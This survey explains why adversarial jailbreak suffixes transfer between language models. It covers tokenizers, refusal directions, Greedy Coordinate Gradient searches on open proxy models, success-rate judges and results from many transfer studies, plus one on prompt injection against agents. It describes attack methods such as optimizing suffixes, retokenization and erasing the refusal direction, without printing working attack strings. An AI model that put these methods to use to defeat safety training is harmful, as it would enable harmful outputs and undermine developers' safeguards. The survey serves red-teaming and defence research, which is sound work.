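# Why tokenization and architecture choices change which adversarial attacks transfer between models

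## How text reaches a language model and what it means for an attack to transfer

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input designed to make the model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak transfers when someone finds it on one model, the source model, and it also works on another, the target model. Transfer matters because the developers of the leading commercial systems keep their models' internals private. An attacker, or a red team looking for weaknesses on the developer's behalf, can search for jailbreaks on a model with public weights and try them on the private one, where they sometimes work but often fail.

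Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers, where a slightly altered picture that fools one classifier will often fool another. Image classifiers receive much the same grid of pixels, but two language models given the same sentence usually receive different inputs, because each model has its own tokenizer, a program that splits text into numbered units called tokens.

### From string to tokens

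*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer as an encoder, which turns strings into token sequences, and a decoder, which turns them back into strings. Both use the same full set of tokens, called the vocabulary. Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) so that translation systems could handle words missing from their dictionaries.

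BPE starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a training text. A toy dictionary from Sennrich and colleagues contains four words with their counts: *low* (5), *lower* (2), *newest* (6) and *widest* (3). The first merge creates *es*, because *e*+*s* occurs nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*, and no pair occurs more often. The second merge joins *es* and *t* into *est*, and the third attaches the end-of-word mark. The fourth joins *l* and *o*, which occur together seven times, and the fifth joins *lo* and *w*. After these five merges, the tokenizer splits *lowest*, which is not in the dictionary, into *low* and *est*.

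Suppose instead that *lower* had occurred ten times in the training text. The most frequent pair would then be *w*+*e*, with sixteen occurrences, and the algorithm would make different merges. After seven merges, with ties going to the pair counted first, it would split *lowest* into *lowe* and *st*, so changing one word's count is enough to move the boundary.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences between tokenizers to their training text, their learning algorithm and the rules that cut text into chunks before merging begins. The vocabularies it compares range from 259 tokens to more than 256,000. The chunking rules affect how numbers are split. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0, according to *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *TokDrift* (2025) lists Qwen among the families that split numbers digit by digit,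 which turns the same number into seven tokens.

Ordinary sentences vary too. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, ran the sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." through a range of tokenizers. It has twelve words and two punctuation marks, so it would take fourteen tokens if every word stayed whole. The Llama 2 tokenizer produces 18 tokens, Llama 3 produces 15 and Llama 4 produces 16. For the position of the cuts, *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) gives the splits of single words:

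| String | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Running | Running |
| RUNNING | RUN · NING | RUNNING |
| Unbelievably | Un · belie · vably | Un · bel · iev · ably |
| UNBELIEVABLY | UN · BEL · IE · V · AB · LY | UN · BEL · IEV · AB · LY |

Even where the pieces coincide, as with *Running*, the two vocabularies generally number them differently. Some notation makes the situation plain. Let s be a string, τ_A the tokenizer of model A, and f_A everything that model A does with the tokens it receives. Given the same string, the two models compute

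f_A(τ_A(s)) and f_B(τ_B(s)).

Only the string s appears in both expressions. Anything an attacker learns about model A reaches model B as a string, which B's tokenizer then splits into its own tokens.

A model's name doesn't reliably indicate which tokenizer it uses. In Roberts and colleagues' mapping, Qwen 1.5 through Qwen 3 share one tokenizer, while Llama changed its tokenizer in version 3 and again in version 4. Models from different companies can also share a tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Meta's OPT reused the one from OpenAI's GPT-2.

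Many token sequences decode to the same string. The word *cat* with a space before it can be a single token, a space followed by *cat*, or a space, *c* and *at*. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. Some attacks use retokenization, which means feeding a model the same text in a different split from the one its encoder would produce. The encoder always picks the same split, the canonical tokenization, and training text normally reaches the model only in that form. Models still handle non-canonical splits fairly well. When Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models randomly chosen non-canonical splits on 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. A change of split therefore need not destroy the meaning of ordinary text, but this is weaker evidence that an attack string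 with no ordinary meaning would still work after such a change.

### From tokens to an answer

Inside the model, each token's number looks up a vector in a table, the embedding table, whose entries the model learned in training. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write each layer as two additions, which in simplified form are

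h_i = x_i + Attn(x_1, …, x_i), and then x_i′ = h_i + MLP(h_i),

where x_i is the vector at position i on entering the layer and x_i′ is the vector on leaving it. MLP stands for a small network that processes every position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. For each position it weighs the current vector against those of all earlier positions and adds in a mixture of what they hold, with more from the ones that match best. After the last layer the model turns the final position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

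Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions. An attack placed at the end of a prompt therefore cannot change the vectors already computed for the request before it, but it can change what later positions collect, including those from which the answer begins.

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents. Developers then train it to answer users and refuse harmful requests. Some use only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, while others add preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse responses. Both kinds of training place the user's words inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

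Refusal leaves a trace in the activations, the vectors that the layers compute. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages taken at a chosen layer and position:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts.

Arditi and colleagues computed r for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, along with the template tokens that follow each instruction. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Erasing the component along r from every activation lowered the refusal rates and produced unsafe answers. Adding r increased refusals, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. These results show that the component along r affects refusal and is not merely correlated with it.

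Later work describes a more complicated mechanism than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals. The directions for safety refusals lie closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or vague requests. *Minionese* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The refusal direction r is therefore probably best treated as a useful one-dimensional summary of a larger mechanism. It is also specific to one model, because two models' activation vectors may have different numbers of coordinates, and even when the numbers match, the coordinates may not correspond.

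### What a gradient-guided search optimizes

Much of the research on transfer concerns adversarial suffixes, which are strings, often nonsensical, that an automated search finds and an attacker appends to a request. The standard method dates from 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Its objective is modest. GCG does not aim at any particular harmful answer, only at a reply that opens by agreeing and restating the request. With t for the suffix as a sequence of model A's tokens, the search tries to make

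L_A(t) = −log p_A(agreeable opening | request, t)

as small as possible. The bet is that a model which has begun to agree will most likely carry on.

The gradient that guides the search estimates how much each possible token would help at a given position in the suffix. It has one entry for every token in A's vocabulary, so it can't be applied directly to a model with a different vocabulary. Zou and colleagues could add the gradients of several versions of Vicuna, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's responses, because those versions share a tokenizer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, could not combine Gemma or Starling models with Llama 2 models in one search because their tokenizers differ.

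The search produces a token sequence t, but the attacker sends a string, dec_A(t), where dec_A is A's decoder. The target receives τ_B(dec_A(t)), a sequence the optimization did not use. Even A's own tokenizer may not return t, since a search over tokens can place side by side two pieces that the tokenizer would have merged. Zou and colleagues reported transfer to several commercial chatbots of 2023, even though these mismatches make it seem unlikely.

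### Access, success rates and judges

GCG needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker can inspect the model's weights and compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and look at the output. To use GCG against a closed model, the attacker has to run the search on a proxy, an open-weight model that stands in for the target.

The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under attack. ASR alone can mislead because some models answer harmful requests without an attack. In tests by Meade and colleagues, Koala-7B, a chat model from 2023, gave harmful responses to 32% of the requests in one benchmark without a suffix. If a suffix raised that rate to 40%, the attack would have added only 8 points. Meade and colleagues therefore report this difference as ΔASR, the ASR with the attack minus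 the ASR without it. They set negative values to zero, so their figures do not show when a suffix reduces harmful responses.

Every ASR also depends on a judge, the model or rule that decides whether a response counts as harmful. Early work often used string matching. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists some thirty phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies, and counts any response without one as a successful attack. This rule counts gibberish as a success, and it counts a fully compliant answer as a failure if the answer mentions that something is illegal, because *illegal* is on the list. Meade and colleagues replaced the rule with Llama-Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used a 70-billion-parameter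 Llama 3 model as the judge and found that it agreed with human raters 98.65% of the time.

The number of responses sampled per attack also affects how much transfer a study reports. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, draw ten responses to each attack and have a judge score them from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful they are. They define a jailbreak's strength as the average score and its success as the highest. A study that draws a single response will tend to report less transfer than one that takes the highest-scoring of ten, even on the same pair of models.

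### Three explanations and a rival cause

The first possible explanation for transfer is shared training data. Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 because they had searched for them on Vicuna, which is in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. (Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the responses of another, the teacher.) They also suggested that some transfer may be normal among models trained on similar data. If this explanation is right, transfer should be high between student and teacher, noticeable between models with common corpora, and low between models with neither link.

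The second candidate explanation for transfer is shared representations. Angell and colleagues hypothesize that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents its input in context, so models with similar representations should have similar flaws. They measure similarity on harmless prompts by checking whether prompts that lie close together in one model's representations also do so in the other's. This method compares neighbours rather than coordinates, so it works for models of any width and vocabulary. If the hypothesis is right, transfer should rise with measured similarity, whatever tokenizers the models use.

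These two accounts are hard to separate because shared training data may be what makes the representations similar. Both predict that imitation training raises transfer, so finding that it does would not favor either one. Testing transfer between models that have either similar representations or shared training data, but not both, could distinguish the accounts.

The third explanation is that transfer depends mainly on the tokenizer. A suffix may succeed because of the particular vectors that the source model learned for particular tokens. If so, transfer should fall when the target model splits the string into different tokens, even if the two models are otherwise similar. It should fall further for nonsensical suffixes than for jailbreaks in readable prose, since the meaning of ordinary words largely survives a new split. Zou and colleagues saw transfer to models that represent the same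 text with entirely different tokens. This is evidence against the strongest form of the explanation, in which a tokenizer mismatch prevents transfer, but a mismatch may still reduce it.

Safety training can hide the effects of tokenizers, data and representations on transfer. Meade and colleagues found that models trained with preference optimization were very hard to jailbreak even with suffixes optimized directly on them, so the failure of a suffix from another model on such a target is no evidence about those effects. Success on a target with weak safety training is also hard to interpret, since almost any suffix may work on it. If attacks transfer better from model A to model B than from B to A, safety training may be part of the reason, because tokenizer overlap and representational similarity are the same in both directions and neither can explain the difference by itself.

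Comparing model families makes it harder to separate the causes of transfer, because two models from one family usually share a tokenizer, architecture, data and safety training, while two from different families may differ in all four. Altıntaş and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training fourteen models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture, initialization and mix of data, but different tokenizers. The amount of text still varied, since each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which came to roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 for Gemma 2's. The fourteen are also pretrained models without safety training, so they have no trained refusals for a jailbreak to overcome.

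## Tests of whether suffixes found on one model work on others

### The first transfer results

In 2023 Zou and colleagues found three suffixes on small open models and tried them on the leading closed models of the time. Two came from searches on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together. The search for the third also included two sizes of Guanaco, an open chat model with the same tokenizer. Each search used 25 harmful requests, and the test used 388 others. The table shows the share of the 388 that each closed model answered harmfully.

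| Closed model (2023) | No attack | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The Vicuna column gives the success rate for the better of two suffixes, while the last column counts a request as a success if any of four attempts worked. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also drew eight responses per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any of them was harmful, so its rates are not comparable with those for GPT-4.

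The suffixes clearly raised attack success rates on every model except Claude 2, but it is less certain how the choice of source models affected those rates. Adding Guanaco as a source model raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. Only one search included Guanaco, so either change may be due to chance.

Several open models that were not used to find the suffixes answered nearly every request. One of them, Pythia-12B, answered almost as many when Zou and colleagues only asked it to begin its reply by agreeing, so its high rate is poor evidence of transfer.

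Zou and colleagues also measured how the transfer rate changed during one search. It rose at first, as the suffix became more effective against the source models, and then fell. The later steps apparently fitted the suffix to features of Vicuna and Guanaco that the closed models lacked.

They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and they allowed for human judgment. According to Meade and colleagues, the metric checked answers against a list of refusal phrases. If so, the rates in the table probably include some answers that were neither refusals nor harmful.

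### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues measured how dependable this kind of transfer is across 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024, including both sizes of Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2. They ran every search three times. For the requests, they drew 25 instructions at random from a less repetitive 50-item selection of AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' benchmark (25 of the original instructions contain the word *bomb*). They used the same 25 for the searches and for measuring transfer, which favours the attack because the searches had already fitted the suffixes to those requests. Llama-Guard judged the responses, and the results are mean ΔASR over three suffixes.

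The first experiment reused three sets of source models from the 2023 work: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. Suffixes from the two Vicuna-only sets transferred to Guanaco-7B, and suffixes from two of the three sets transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat. The mean ΔASR was zero on Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β. These three models gave no harmful answers to AdvBench requests without a suffix, so a mean of zero implies that none of the nine suffixes drew a harmful answer from any of them.

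All three of those models were among the six, out of 13 in total, that had gone through preference optimization. Because Vicuna might be too easy a source, Meade and colleagues also ran searches on those six models, singly and in pairs from the same family, to test whether suffixes strong enough to break a well-defended model would transfer better. Again they saw no consistent transfer. No suffix worked on a Llama 2 model unless the search had used that model.

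Suffixes failed to transfer between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat in either direction. The failure from 13B to 7B is weak evidence because the suffixes found on the 13B model barely worked even there. Their mean ΔASR on that model was only 4 points, and two of the three drew no harmful answers. The failure from 7B to 13B is stronger evidence because searches on the 7B model sometimes found strong suffixes.

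By contrast, a direct search found effective suffixes almost at once for each of three models that had learned to refuse from example answers alone. Meade and colleagues made these models by fine-tuning the Llama 2 7B base model. DistilLlama2-7B learned to imitate the responses of Llama2-7B-Chat, Saferpaca-7B learned from ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples, and SelfAlign-7B learned from synthetic answers based on a few written guidelines. Without an attack, the three look about as safe as the preference-optimized models. Averaged over five benchmarks, DistilLlama2-7B gave harmful responses to 0.20% of requests, Saferpaca-7B to 2.10% and SelfAlign-7B to 4.81%, compared with 1.02% for Starling-7B-β.

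Suffixes from other models also transferred more easily to this group. For each target, Meade and colleagues reported the best result from 21 sets of source models. Even these best results showed almost no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, but a large amount to Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B. Saferpaca-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat were trained from the same base model, so they share an architecture and pretraining, and the difference in their vulnerability must come from later training. Preference optimization is the obvious candidate, but Meta's safety training was also far more extensive than Saferpaca-7B's 2,000 examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount.

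These findings don't contradict the 2023 results of Zou and colleagues, who showed that some suffixes work on some other models. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of those results with the original string-matching metric, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also asked whether most searches yield a suffix that transfers, and whether a suffix from one source works on most other models, and they answered no to both. They say that suffixes capable of breaking preference-optimized models may still exist. GPT-3.5 is preference-optimized, and suffixes found on other models did break it, perhaps because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's responses.

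### What these results imply about tokenizers

Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat use the same tokenizer, so a suffix found on one reaches the other as the same sequence of tokens, unless tokenizing the string again changes them. The suffixes still failed to transfer, so a shared tokenizer is not sufficient for transfer. This pair provides little evidence about whether a shared tokenizer helps, because the 13B model resisted even most of the suffixes that Meade and colleagues had found on it.

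The early experiments tested suffixes on targets with many different tokenizers, but each joint search used models that shared one, because GCG can add gradients only over a common vocabulary. These experiments therefore can't show whether searching across several tokenizers, which later methods made possible, would yield suffixes that depend less on any one of them. They also provide little evidence about how a tokenizer mismatch affects transfer, because targets whose tokenizers differed from Vicuna's usually differed in training as well.

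### Transfer between families in later tests

In *LARGO*, Li, Wang and Mao (2025) describe an attack that produces fluent, harmless-looking suffixes. They compared it with GCG, which produces nonsensical ones, on two Llama 2 chat models from 2023 and on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model from 2024. They then tried the suffixes found on each model on the other models and on Qwen 2.5.

| Suffixes found on | Tried on | GCG | LARGO |
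|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | 5.13% | 13.10% |
| Llama 2 7B | Phi-3 4B | 1.28% | 19.05% |
| Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.85% | 13.10% |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | 12.50% | 31.37% |
| Llama 2 13B | Phi-3 4B | 7.50% | 23.53% |
| Llama 2 13B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 12.50% | 8.82% |
| Phi-3 4B | Llama 2 7B | 0.92% | 12.03% |
| Phi-3 4B | Llama 2 13B | 0.92% | 7.59% |
| Phi-3 4B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.75% | 13.29% |

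These rates have an unusual denominator because Li and colleagues tested only the suffixes that had already worked on the source model. LARGO succeeded on 51% of 200 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 13B, or 102 requests, so the 31.37% transfer rate to 7B corresponds to 32 of 102 suffixes. Over all 200 requests, the rate would be 16%. GCG's 12.50% rate for the same pair corresponds to five of 40 suffixes. Testing only successful suffixes probably also favours easy requests, since a request that is easy to attack on one model may be easy to attack on others.

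The highest figure in the table is for transfer between two models of the same family, and Li and colleagues suggest that similar architectures made transfer easier. The results for Llama 2 7B as the source do not fit this explanation well. Its LARGO suffixes worked exactly as often on Qwen 2.5, which has a different developer and tokenizer, as on Llama 2 13B, and more often on Phi-3. The results within the Llama 2 family also differ greatly by direction, at 31.37% and 13.10%, although the architectures and tokenizers are the same in both directions. Ball and colleagues saw a similar imbalance between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

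LARGO's readable suffixes transferred better than GCG's nonsense suffixes in eight of the nine pairings, and they seem to have an advantage that a change of tokenizer can't explain. The tokenizer explanation predicts that nonsense should suffer more than prose when a new tokenizer splits it differently. But GCG also did worse between the two Llama 2 models, which share a tokenizer, and it did better only from Llama 2 13B to Qwen 2.5, which use different ones. Some counts were as small as five out of 40, so which method came out ahead in any single pairing means little.

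Another possible reason for LARGO's success is that irrelevant text distracts the model. To test this on the source models, Li and colleagues generated fluent paragraphs in the same way but without optimization. These paragraphs jailbroke Llama 2 7B on 2.0% of requests, Llama 2 13B on 2.5% and Phi-3 on 5.5%. LARGO's transfer rates to those three models are all higher, so at least part of what the optimization found seems to transfer.

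In a larger test of GCG, transfer depended heavily on the target model. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 attacks from each of 20 source models to evaluate a defence. Without a defence, Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, answered about 36% of the transferred attacks harmfully. On requests from a second benchmark, HarmBench, with five source models, the rate was 11.8% on Mistral and 5.3% over all five undefended targets, which date from 2023 or 2024. Mistral was much easier to break than the other targets, so a result on Mistral alone would exaggerate transfer, and a single average would hide the difference.

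### Suffixes that identify a model

A suffix that works on only one model is of little use to an attacker with a closed target, but it can help a developer check whether another company's product secretly runs on the developer's model. Two research groups built identification methods on this idea in 2024, and the error rates of those methods measure how specific a suffix can be.

*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) used GCG on a harmless request for four random digits. The suffix steers the source model to a number chosen beforehand, which another model should give by chance about once in 10,000 answers. Suffixes found on Llama-2-7B-chat made that model give the chosen number in 95.2% of valid answers, and the false positive rate on other models was 0.2%. The two rates were 97.0% and 0.01% for suffixes found on Vicuna-7B, and 100% and 0.01% for those found on Guanaco-7B.

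The 13B versions of the same three models never gave the chosen number. Gubri and colleagues also made suffixes jointly on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. These worked on both models in more than 80% of trials but never on the 13B versions. This shows a failure to transfer more clearly than the Llama 2 result in the jailbreak study, because the suffixes were strong on their source models and safety training is very unlikely to have blocked them, since there is no reason to refuse a request for four digits.

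To reach these rates, Gubri and colleagues had to keep hints of the target number out of the suffixes. When they allowed any token, the false positive rate for Llama 2 suffixes rose to 3.82%. When they banned only digits, it was 1.35%, because the search still found number words and numerals in other notations. One of these suffixes contained enough fragments of its target number that Guanaco-13B consistently answered with that number. Some of the transfer therefore came from content that any capable model could read, and it largely disappeared when the filter removed that content.

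A jailbreak suffix has a much easier task, since any of a vast number of compliant answers will do. Gubri and colleagues also ran longer searches than Zou and colleagues had, which tends to make a suffix more specific to the model it was found on. Their near-zero rates are best read as proof that a suffix can be almost perfectly specific to one model, not as a prediction of how often jailbreaks transfer.

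In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted an identifier that would survive fine-tuning. For each of 50 simple questions, they searched on Llama-2-7B for a prefix that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer, such as that the sun rises in the north. They built the prefixes from word fragments and excluded words related to the answer. They also made a comparison set with GCG, without those restrictions. The table shows how often other models gave the chosen wrong answers.

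| Models tested | ProFLingo prefixes | GCG prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B | 18–58% | 20–68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10% | 34% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 6% | 6% |
| Eight unrelated models | 0–4% | 4–16% |

Both sets of prefixes worked at least 90% of the time on Llama-2-7B. Models fine-tuned from it kept part of this vulnerability, and unrelated models had almost none. Llama-2-13B, which has the same tokenizer but different weights, scored 10% with the ProFLingo prefixes, lower than any of the fine-tuned models. That is only five wrong answers out of 50 questions, but like the TRAP experiment, it suggests that shared weights matter more than a shared tokenizer. The GCG prefixes worked much more often on Llama-2-13B, and they also worked on some unrelated models. Jin and colleagues attribute such false positives to meaning in the text of the prefixes.

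One result doesn't fit this account. Prefixes found on Mistral-7B-v0.1 worked on 70% of questions when tested on Mistral-7B-v0.2, but on only 14–32% when tested on eight models fine-tuned from v0.1. Jin and colleagues regard v0.2 as a separately trained model and attribute the high rate to similar data, structure or training. If they are right, two models can share a very specific weakness without sharing weights.

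Fine-tuning gradually reduces the weakness. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B further on an ordinary instruction dataset, the rate fell from 96% to 62% after only 800 examples, and its lowest value during training on 240,000 examples was 24%. *Snare* (2026) reports that jailbreak suffixes found on a base model stopped working once the model received a LoRA adapter (a small set of additional trained weights), even though the architecture and most of the weights stayed the same. The adapter appears to be part of a defence, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

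### How measurement choices change the figures

The measured transfer rate can change several-fold depending on how success is judged. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested attack prompts found on each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models against the other three. The prompts came from an evolutionary search and are not suffixes, but the same problem affects suffix tests. When a judge had to find the response harmful, transfer ranged from 1.4% to 7.9%, compared with success rates of 12.3–33.7% on the generation used in the search. When any response other than a refusal counted, transfer ranged from 14% to 52%. The first version of the paper reported these higher figures as transfer, although most of the responses counted were harmless.

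Measured success rates for suffixes also depend on how responses are scored. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), one suffix succeeded on 68.2% of 22 test requests according to a list of refusal phrases, but on 31.8% according to the HarmBench judge. Li and colleagues added a check for topic words to their phrase list, but LARGO's measured success rate on Llama 2 7B still fell from 42.0% to 28.0% under a stricter judge based on GPT-4. Their transfer table uses the more lenient rule. If the stricter judge reduced those results by a similar proportion, the 31.37% transfer rate would fall to about 21%.

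Some attacks can be scored without a judge of this kind. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending an email. Attacks that GCG found on Qwen3-4B succeeded on that model 24.1% of the time, and attacks from small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Because a program checked the agent's actions, an overly strict judge can't explain that failure.

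Randomness in the suffix search is a second source of variation. Meade and colleagues repeated one of the 2023 experiments on Llama 2 7B, using the original metric and requests that were not used in the search. Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of 84.0%. The best of three new suffixes reached 59.7%, and the mean was 38.0% with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. On Vicuna-7B, the best was 93.3% and the mean 75.8%. These rates were measured on the source model, where a suffix should be most reliable, so transfer rates based on one or two searches deserve at least as much caution.

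How a study chooses its suffix therefore matters a great deal. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2, each found for a single request. Most jailbroke the model on over 2% of the requests tested, and the strongest did so on 20–60%. Two studies using this collection could report success rates that differ tenfold, depending on whether they report a typical suffix or the best one. Choosing the best suffix by its results on the target model, as in the Vicuna column of the 2023 table, also assumes that the attacker can try several suffixes on that model.

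Counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes works raises the rate further, though by less than one might expect. On GPT-4 in 2023, one suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests and another on 29.1%. If their successes were independent, at least one of the two would work on

1 − (1 − 0.345)(1 − 0.291) ≈ 53.6%

of requests. All four attempts together reached only 46.9%. The suffixes must have broken many of the same requests, so part of the variation lies in the requests and not in the suffixes. A benchmark with more of the easily broken requests will then show more transfer, whichever models it compares.

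### Why success within a family explains little

Models in the same family share several possible causes of transfer, so more accurate measurement would not show which one is responsible. Li and colleagues credit the architecture for LARGO's 31.37% transfer rate from Llama 2 13B to 7B, but all three explanations for transfer predict a high rate for this pair, so the result doesn't favour any of them.

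*JailBound* (2026) illustrates the same problem with newer models and with attack prompts that are not suffixes. Attacks from Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 60.6% of requests to Qwen3.5-9B, 43.9% to a Gemma 3 model, 41.2% to Llama-3.1-8B and 29.5% to GPT-4.1. The rate was highest for the target from the same developer, as a family effect would predict. But these rates don't subtract the harmful answers that each model gives without the optimized attack, and Qwen3.5-9B may just refuse less often than the other three. The low transfer among Gemma generations also shows that attacks don't always transfer between models from the same developer.

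Failures to transfer between closely related models are easier to interpret, because they show that the features the models share are not enough, even together, for a suffix to transfer. The most informative pairs differ in only one respect. Saferpaca-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat come close. They share a base model but differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to suffixes found on other models, which suggests that their later training explains the difference. Ordinary model families contain no pair that differs only in its tokenizer.

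## A mathematical account of which attacks can transfer, and its experimental tests

### Lessons from image classifiers

Before 2020, researchers studying image classifiers had already linked transfer to shared training data and to the angle between two models' gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a function that turns an input x into a number f(x). With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

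E[y · f(x)] > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if a small, deliberate change to each image can destroy the feature's correlation with the correct label. For example, a faint texture that people overlook might help a classifier recognize cats.

To find out whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They changed each picture slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to a new class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled *cat*. They trained new networks on only these pictures and tested them on ordinary ones. The networks got 63.3% right when the new labels were random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The 43.7% result is more convincing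 because the visible content of those training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so the networks could only have learned anything correct from the small alterations.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on pictures altered in this way with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from these pictures. This fits the idea that attacks transfer when two networks learn the same non-robust features from their data, though the evidence from five architectures is only a correlation.

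Later work narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are much less useful when a network is trained under a different paradigm, and that adversarial examples transfer poorly between paradigms. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that examples made on a classifier trained to resist attacks transfer better than those made on an ordinary one. Meade and colleagues saw no such advantage for suffixes found on well-defended language models.

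Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two classifiers' losses with respect to the input. Each gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises that classifier's error fastest. The best change of length ε against classifier A therefore points along g_A:

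δ = ε g_A / |g_A|.

If the change is small, it raises B's loss by about

δ · g_B = ε |g_B| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on B would raise its loss by ε|g_B|, so the transferred attack keeps a share of cos θ. At 60 degrees it keeps half of the effect, and at 90 degrees it keeps none.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits and Android malware, with classifiers ranging from linear models to small neural networks. Attacks transferred better between classifiers whose gradients were more closely aligned. Among models trained with the same algorithm, attacks built on simpler models transferred better, and more complex models were easier to attack. The paper's explanation is that a complex model's loss has many irregularities specific to its training sample, and an attack can fit one of those.

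The formula applies only when g_A and g_B have the same coordinates, which is true for two image classifiers that read the same pixels but not for two language models with different vocabularies.

### Two networks that compute the same function

In 2024 two research groups reported that images optimized to jailbreak one vision-language model, which reads pictures as well as text, almost never jailbroke another. This was surprising, since adversarial images transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks sometimes transfer between language models. To explain the difference, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks that change the input can transfer, but attacks that change a model's internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations line up geometrically.

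They begin with an idealized pair of networks. Network A turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and combines those numbers with fixed weights w, called the readout:

f_A(x) = w · φ(x).

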